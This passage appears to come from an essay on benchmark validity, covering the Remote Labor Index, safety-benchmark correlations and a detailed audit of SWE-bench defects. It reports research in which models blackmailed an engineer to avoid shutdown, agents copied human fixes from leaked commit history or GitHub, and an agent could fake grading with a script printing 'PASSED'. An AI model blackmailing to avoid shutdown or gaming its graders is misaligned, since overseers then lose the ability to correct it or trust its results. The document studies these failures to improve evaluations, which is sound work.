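Benchmark designers can move closer to real work without running a trial. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had done the work for pay. The projects include architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent gets the original brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

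In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six of the projects (2.5%). According to Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model scored 41.3% in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With this many projects, a score near 41% has a standard error of about three points, so chance explains neither the rise since 2025 nor the lead over the other two models. Better harnesses may explain part of the rise, but this hardly matters to a client, who gets the model and the harness together.

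Mazeika and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI was far from capable of handling the diverse demands of remote work. That was a fair conclusion from the 2.5% result, but it was out of date within 13 months.

The index still excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes back-end development, the parts of software that users don't see, because graders couldn't easily check it in a web browser. These exclusions made a standard comparison possible, so even here the designers gave up realism for control. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a score of 100% might still do worse than people at the excluded work. The score also doesn't include the effort of finding out which 59% of the projects the agent got wrong.

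The grading may be less reliable now than it was at the start. The graders agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, but almost all the work failed. Two graders who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time, so the 94.4% figure is weak evidence that people agree on what counts as good work. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex. It would be useful to measure agreement again on work from models that succeed on two projects in five.

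### What safety benchmarks measure

Evidence on safety in use is scarcer, and for years it was unclear whether safety benchmarks measured anything separate from capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*. They found the single dimension along which chat models differed most across 12 capability benchmarks, and used each model's position on it as a capability score. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on a safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

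Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a composite of 12 capability tests. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, which both reward answers that people prefer and which Ren and colleagues treat as tests of alignment. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. This comparison slightly overstates the overlap between safety and capability, because a test usually correlates more strongly with a composite than with any single test in it. Even so, a developer could train a larger model and advertise the resulting rise in its "safety" score as progress on safety.

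Later work suggests that this is less true of newer benchmarks. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how prone models are to unsafe behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, and finds that this propensity correlates only weakly with general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models tested and also among the most prone to unsafe behaviour.

But a benchmark can be independent of capability without measuring safety in general. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three separate abilities. One is essentially how strictly a model refuses requests. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises needless refusals. A developer could therefore look safer or less safe depending on which of these tests it reported.

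*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested whether agent-safety benchmarks can substitute for one another and found that three of them ranked the same 18 models differently. Across an initial seven models, a correlation of −0.64 suggested a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests compliance with harmful requests. Across 18 models the correlation was +0.02, so the apparent trade-off was probably due to the small sample. The paper also found that a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.690 on R-Judge, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

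### Training to the test

Even a benchmark that measures something relevant to safety can lose its value once developers train on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data brought it to about 1%.

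Yet training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it removes the visible symptom and makes the broader problem harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such cases, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

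A different dataset worked better. In it, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice. The assistant faced no dilemma itself and took no actions, so the examples looked quite unlike the test. Training on them improved the test result just as much with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader audit. By Cronbach and Meehl's standard for coaching, that counts as a real improvement. Kutasov and colleagues could tell only because they had audits they hadn't trained on. But those audits are also simulations, and a model that recognises them may behave differently in use.

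### Why a safety claim needs more

Suppose A's developer tests it on 500 risky requests and sees no harmful action. Showing that A is safe is still harder than showing that it can fix bugs. One verified repair proves that A can fix at least one bug, but A could still cause harm after any number of harmless responses.

If a system has no failures in 500 independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. If people gave A a million such requests, a 0.6% rate would mean 6,000 harmful actions. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. For bug fixing, by contrast, an error of half a percentage point in the success rate would seldom change anyone's decision.

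The calculation also assumes that users send requests like those in the test. An attacker looks for the requests that work and can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore recommends that evaluators fix the number of attempts in advance and state what the attacker can do. It found no broad safety protocol that developers apply consistently across leading models, so the figures developers publish are often not comparable.

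Some conditions can't be in the test because nobody has met them yet, such as a new tool that lets A spend money or a task that runs for a month. A larger sample of today's requests won't include them either. For these conditions, the developer needs an argument about why A behaves well, or limits on what A can do if it doesn't. A benchmark score can therefore be only one part of a case for safety, alongside monitoring, restricted permissions and a way to stop the system.

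Relative safety claims are less demanding. If the company only wants to know which of two models follows harmful instructions less often, a good ranking might be enough.

### When rankings transfer

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the study of how practice on test tasks distorts scores, bases a general defence of benchmarks on this point. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he accepts that absolute scores don't carry over even between similar datasets, and calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". The best evidence that rankings carry over is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that its creators made as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the number of designs at six,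 which would fall into that order by chance one time in 720.

ImageNot supports a claim about ways of building models. A and B are finished products with different training data, and the evidence on such products is less clear. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) cites earlier findings that rankings of language models often vary substantially across related tasks. Rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed more once every model had adapted to each benchmark before the test. This suggests that unequal practice on the benchmarks causes much of the disagreement. But a company that uses A without further training cares about the ranking before this adaptation. People's preferences also vary. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) finds that grouping votes by language and task separates models more sharply than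 grouping them at random, so a single overall ranking can hide which model is better for a particular use.

The most direct recent support for scores carrying over to real work comes from *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the effects of changes in a company. *RehearsalBench* set criteria for agreement in advance, then compared its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes. The correlation was 0.92, and the benchmark picked the better forecaster in 89% of pairs. The interval runs from 0.50 to 0.92, and the correlation falls to 0.73 without two changes at American banks. The models' scores on the real changes also didn't differ significantly overall (p = 0.07), so the ranking on real changes was uncertain too. *SHELF* (2026) also fixed its rule before most of its tests, and found that an artificial library catalogue ranked 24 models much as two real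 collections did.

These results are good reason to take a benchmark's ranking seriously when the new setting is similar and the gaps are large. A four-point lead is less reliable, since models ranked close together are the most likely to swap places. A ranking also can't show whether either model meets a 60% threshold or stays within a limit on harmful actions.

### Forecasts registered before release

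METR's first trial suggests a way to test how much benchmark scores help people predict a model's performance in use. METR recorded experts' forecasts in advance, so nobody could claim afterwards to have expected the slowdown. Before a new model's release, forecasters could likewise put on record their predictions of how many of its repairs, say, 40 companies will still use after three months, how many hours programmers will spend on each repair, and how often the model will exceed its permissions. Half of the forecasters, chosen at random, would see the model's benchmark scores, while the others would see only its price, developer and release date.

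If the forecasters with the scores did clearly better over several releases, that would show that the scores help predict those outcomes, and the size of the improvement would measure how much. If they did no better, the benchmark could still be useful for research, but companies would have little reason to choose models by it. To compare models A and B, the organisers should also assign them to companies at random, since companies that pick A may differ from those that pick B.

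The method would work less well for catastrophic failures, which 40 companies would probably never see. Forecasters could instead predict more common warning signs, such as an agent disabling a safeguard. Someone would still have to show that models with fewer warning signs also cause fewer disasters.

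## What each view finds when applied to SWE-bench

The invented comparison of A and B has the same number of tasks as SWE-bench Verified. Many people have searched SWE-bench and its successors for faults, so we can compare what they found with what each of the three views would have led them to look for.

### How the benchmark works and how it changed

Each task in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, starts from a bug report or feature request, called an issue, that programmers had already resolved on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then grade the patch, which must pass all of them. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while the others check that everything else still works. The programmers'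 own fix, known as the gold patch, serves as the reference solution. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, count 2,294 such tasks from 12 widely used Python repositories.

Three later versions tried to improve on the original:

- SWE-bench Verified (2024) is a subset that OpenAI selected. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions, and OpenAI kept 500.
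- SWE-Bench Pro (2025) has 731 public tasks from 11 repositories in several programming languages. The repairs are longer, and people wrote a fuller specification for each task.
- SWE-Bench Pro V2 (October 2026) is a corrected version of Pro with 642 tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that they repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89.

Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Many of the known defects cause a correct solution to fail or an incorrect one to pass.

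### Tests that accept wrong patches

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, 2025) examined 251 patches that had passed every test, all written by SWE-agent running GPT-4. Three programmers compared each patch with the gold patch and concluded that 62 (24.70%) had passed only because the tests were weak. Of these, 33 were incomplete, 19 were incorrect, and 10 changed different files or functions from the gold patch. The last group is debatable, since programmers can sometimes fix a bug in more than one place. For another 84 patches (33.47%), the issue or the comments below it contained the solution or hinted at it.

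In 2024, Aleithan and colleagues reported 31.08% for weak tests and 32.67% for leaked solutions, based on the same 251 patches. A later paper gives 12.75% for incorrect patches that pass, but this counts only the 32 patches that the 2024 version called incorrect and excludes the incomplete or misplaced ones. By 2025, only 19 still counted as incorrect, which explains most of the fall from 31.08% to 24.70%. Since the patches were the same, the reviewers must have reclassified some of them.

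Aleithan also reports that the agent's score falls from 12.47% to 4.58% without the suspicious patches. However, the 12.47% includes 35 successes that the programmers never reviewed, because the logs didn't confirm that every test had passed. If we count only confirmed passes, removing the suspicious patches lowers the score from 10.94% to 4.58%.

According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), SWE-bench's validation process passed some wrong patches because it ran only the tests that the original programmers had modified along with their fix. Running the other tests as well lowered performance by 4.5%.

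*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later used a language model to search more aggressively for wrong patches. The model first wrote tests for code that the existing tests missed. It then wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed, and new tests to catch them. On Verified, the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.78%) from the top 30 agents that had previously passed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. The second-place agent lost only 12.0 points, so unequal losses like these could erase a four-point lead like A's.

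Some of these rejections may be too harsh. In one task, 25 patches failed because they didn't convert non-text passwords, such as numbers, to text. The gold patch does this, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords. They also used language models to loosen tests that depended too closely on the gold patch, and those models can make mistakes.

### Tests that reject correct patches

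OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the opposite fault, in which tests reject correct repairs. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task import a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair fails if the model gives the function another name.

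OpenAI chose the 138 tasks, which make up 27.6% of Verified, because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% found to be flawed isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. If all the other tasks were sound, the overall share would be 16.4%. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that 5% to 10% of Verified's tasks are invalid, and says the figure depends on how strictly one judges them.

OpenAI initially recommended Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken.

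To produce V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing tasks that automated audits had flagged. If a test required something missing from the instruction, the engineers usually added it to the instruction and left the test alone. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed. In one task about listing Mac applications, the test required a name without ".app", but the instruction didn't include this requirement. All five systems failed the task before the correction and solved it afterwards.

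Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in V2, so V2 can't have many overly strict tests, but it could still have weak ones. Dan and colleagues classified only 34 of Pro's 731 tasks as having insufficient tests, and discarded 33 of those because the engineers weren't writing new tests. *SWE-ABS*, by contrast, strengthened the tests for about half of Verified's tasks and for a similar share of a sample from Pro. Reviewers can easily miss what a test fails to check, so some V2 tasks probably still accept wrong patches.

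### Answers within the agent's reach

Aleithan tested how much the leaked solutions mattered by removing solutions and hints from 64 issues that another agent had solved. The agent still solved 39 of them. The 25 failures probably overstate the effect of the leaks, since agents' results vary between runs and the test included only issues the agent had already solved. The edits also removed descriptions of expected behaviour, which a programmer would normally have. Some of the leaks Aleithan counted may never have reached a model, because they were in the comments and, according to OpenAI, a model gets only the original text of the issue.

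Models can also remember repairs from training. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models only an issue's text and asked which file contained the bug. The models identified the correct file up to 76% of the time. They could have guessed some files from clues in the issue or from general knowledge of a famous project, so a comparison with other repositories is more informative. Song (2026) reports in *Cross-Context Verification* that the best result on other repositories was 53%. The difference suggests memorisation, although issues from those repositories may also contain fewer clues.

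Recall is especially helpful when the tests are too strict. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. The model's chain of thought included the fact that a later version of Django, the software it was repairing, had added this parameter. An equally skilled model without that knowledge would probably have failed.

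Some agents could look up the answer. Each agent works in a container, an isolated copy of the repository and the software it needs. In 2025, users reported that the repository history in SWE-bench's containers held changes programmers had made after the issue, including the repair. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found that models had used this history to copy the human repair. Users found the same leak in SWE-bench Pro.

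Models could also find answers on the open internet. While Dan and colleagues were revising Pro, one model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. Dan and colleagues therefore removed the future history and cut off all network access except to the model.

They also found that the grader ran in the same container the agent had just used, so an agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks without changing any code. V2 applies each patch to a fresh copy of the repository before grading it.

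### Passing the tests and getting merged

A patch could pass every hidden test, even if all the tests were correct, and still be unacceptable to the software's maintainers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of Verified's repositories reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They rejected many for poor code quality, and others because the patches broke something else or didn't fix the problem.

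Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had once accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. After adjusting for this, the rate at which they would merge the models' patches was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic test score. The adjustment is uncertain because the sample is small, but if the true acceptance rate for human repairs were 55%, the gap would still be about 16 points.

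METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may also do better.

METR found less evidence of overly strict tests than OpenAI did. When maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they accepted a patch for only one of 27 issues. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because the true share could be almost 20% with a sample this small, and a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong for another reason.

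*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents follow a project's design rules, such as how it handles errors. The study collected 1,787 rules from programmers' reviews of earlier changes and linked them to 495 issues from Verified and Pro. Agents passed the tests on 70% to 76% of the Verified issues, but rates of full compliance with the design rules were only 33% to 50%. Passing and compliance were almost unrelated, with an association of at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). A language model judged compliance, and its errors could have hidden part of a real relationship.

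One of their examples is a Django issue about duplicate database results. Developers once accepted a patch that called distinct(), but they later reverted it because it didn't handle duplicates correctly in PostgreSQL. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro proposed the same function and passed all the tests. Yu and colleagues treat this as a design problem, but someone else could equally call it a weak test.

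### The defects under the four headings

The table classifies the main defects. An asterisk marks those that fit two kinds of validity.

| Defect | Validity threatened | Would the measurement view find it? | How people found it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The issue gives away the solution | Construct | Yes, as an irrelevant influence on scores | Aleithan: programmers compared patches and issues | Remove the solution from the text or drop the task |
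| Tests accept wrong patches | Construct | Yes, as missing coverage of the construct | Aleithan: manual review; *SWE-ABS*: new tests | Add tests or drop the task |
| Tests demand unstated details* | Construct; internal if prior exposure helps one model pass | Yes, as an irrelevant influence | OpenAI: engineers reviewed tasks that a model often failed | State the requirement or drop the task |
| The model remembers the repair* | Internal and construct | Yes, by comparing familiar and new tasks | Liang and colleagues: models named files without the repository; OpenAI: models reproduced patches | Use new or private tasks |
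| The agent can look up the repair* | Internal and construct | Probably not from the tasks and scores alone | User reports and agents' logs | Remove future commits and block the network |
| The agent can interfere with the grader* | Internal and construct | Probably not from the tasks and scores alone | Dan and colleagues: logs and a scripted attack | Grade in a fresh container |
| Maintainers would reject the patch* | Construct and external | Yes, by comparing scores with an outside standard | METR: blind review | Add human review or narrow the claim |
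| The patch breaks design rules* | Construct and external | Yes, by checking whether passing predicts good design | Yu, Wang and colleagues: rules from past reviews | Score design separately |

The measurement view works well here because most of the defects concern what a pass means. It also distinguishes weak tests, which leave out part of the construct, from overly strict ones, which add something irrelevant. But the leaks in the containers and the exposed grader were faults in how people ran the benchmark, and someone who studied only the tasks and their correlations could easily miss them.

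Under the experimental view, it also matters whether a defect affects both models equally. If weak tests gave A and B the same number of undeserved passes, A's lead would stay the same. The harness matters too. In the main results for V2, Kimi K3 scored 97.5% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%, but in different harnesses. Dan and colleagues also ran Kimi K3 in two other harnesses, and in one it scored 96.0%, below Astra. The order of the two models could therefore depend on the harness, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance anyway.

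None of the defects in the table mainly threatens conclusion validity. The earlier analyses of repositories and neighbouring leaderboard entries did find threats to conclusion validity, but these were in the comparisons people made with the scores, so reviewing tasks one at a time wouldn't have revealed them.

### Would the taxonomy have helped?

None of these audits seems to have started from the four kinds of validity. Aleithan's programmers compared patches, *SWE-ABS* generated tests, METR consulted maintainers, and others read logs. SWE-bench therefore provides no example of anyone using the taxonomy to find a defect that other methods missed, which supports the critics who say that lists of threats do little.

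Knowing about a threat wasn't enough either. When OpenAI created Verified, it asked engineers to look for tests that reject correct repairs. They still missed dozens of flawed tasks, which OpenAI found only after running a stronger model 64 times. Similarly, Dan and colleagues had a language model and a human auditor compare instructions with tests, and these checks flagged 161 tasks. They then found problems in 39 more by running capable agents and examining their failures. A taxonomy heading might have prompted someone to look, but it couldn't have replaced these runs.

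The labels also give little help in choosing remedies. Weak tests and strict tests both threaten construct validity, but weak tests need more checks and strict ones may need fewer. If a benchmark's developers respond to weak tests by checking everything the gold patch does, the new tests can end up requiring details that the issue doesn't state. A description such as "the test requires a function name that the issue doesn't mention" is much more useful to them than the label "construct validity". "Internal validity" is somewhat more helpful for leaked commits, since developers can infer from it that every agent should have the same access. As with contamination, though, equal access alone wouldn't make the scores trustworthy.

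Two analysts would also often disagree about the label, because six of the eight defects in the table fit two kinds of threat and the choice depends partly on the claim. A maintainer's rejection threatens construct validity if the claim is that the model writes good repairs, and external validity if the claim is that its benchmark success will carry over to real projects.

Nobody seems to have measured how often people agree on the four kinds for SWE-bench, but more concrete labels already cause disagreement. In OpenAI's audit of Pro, human reviewers' labels overlapped with those from an AI-assisted review in 74% of cases. The humans often chose several labels for one task, which makes some overlap more likely. They chose insufficient tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. In Song's small study of nine tasks, one task was labelled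 a pure test flaw in one analysis and both a test flaw and contamination in another.

A scheme with fewer overlaps might work better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) says that a passing score supports a capability claim only if the benchmark matches the intended work, the solution doesn't depend on earlier or current exposure to the answer, and the grader rejects incorrect work. Each defect in the table fits at least one of these conditions fairly naturally, and the conditions suggest what to check. But they don't cover chance, and the third concerns only wrong patches that pass, so a test that rejects correct patches has no obvious place. Someone could compare the schemes by asking several engineers to label V2's 89 discarded tasks under each scheme and measuring how often they agree.

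The repeated leak of future commits is the best argument for keeping a list of faults found in earlier benchmarks. Users reported the leak in SWE-bench in 2025 and in SWE-bench Pro the same year, and another report about Pro followed in 2026. Someone had to examine what agents could reach to find the leak the first time, and no general taxonomy would have replaced that. But once the leak was known, a short list could have prompted the developers of the next benchmark to check their containers. An entry such as "delete every commit made after the issue" would have been enough, whichever kind of validity it came under.
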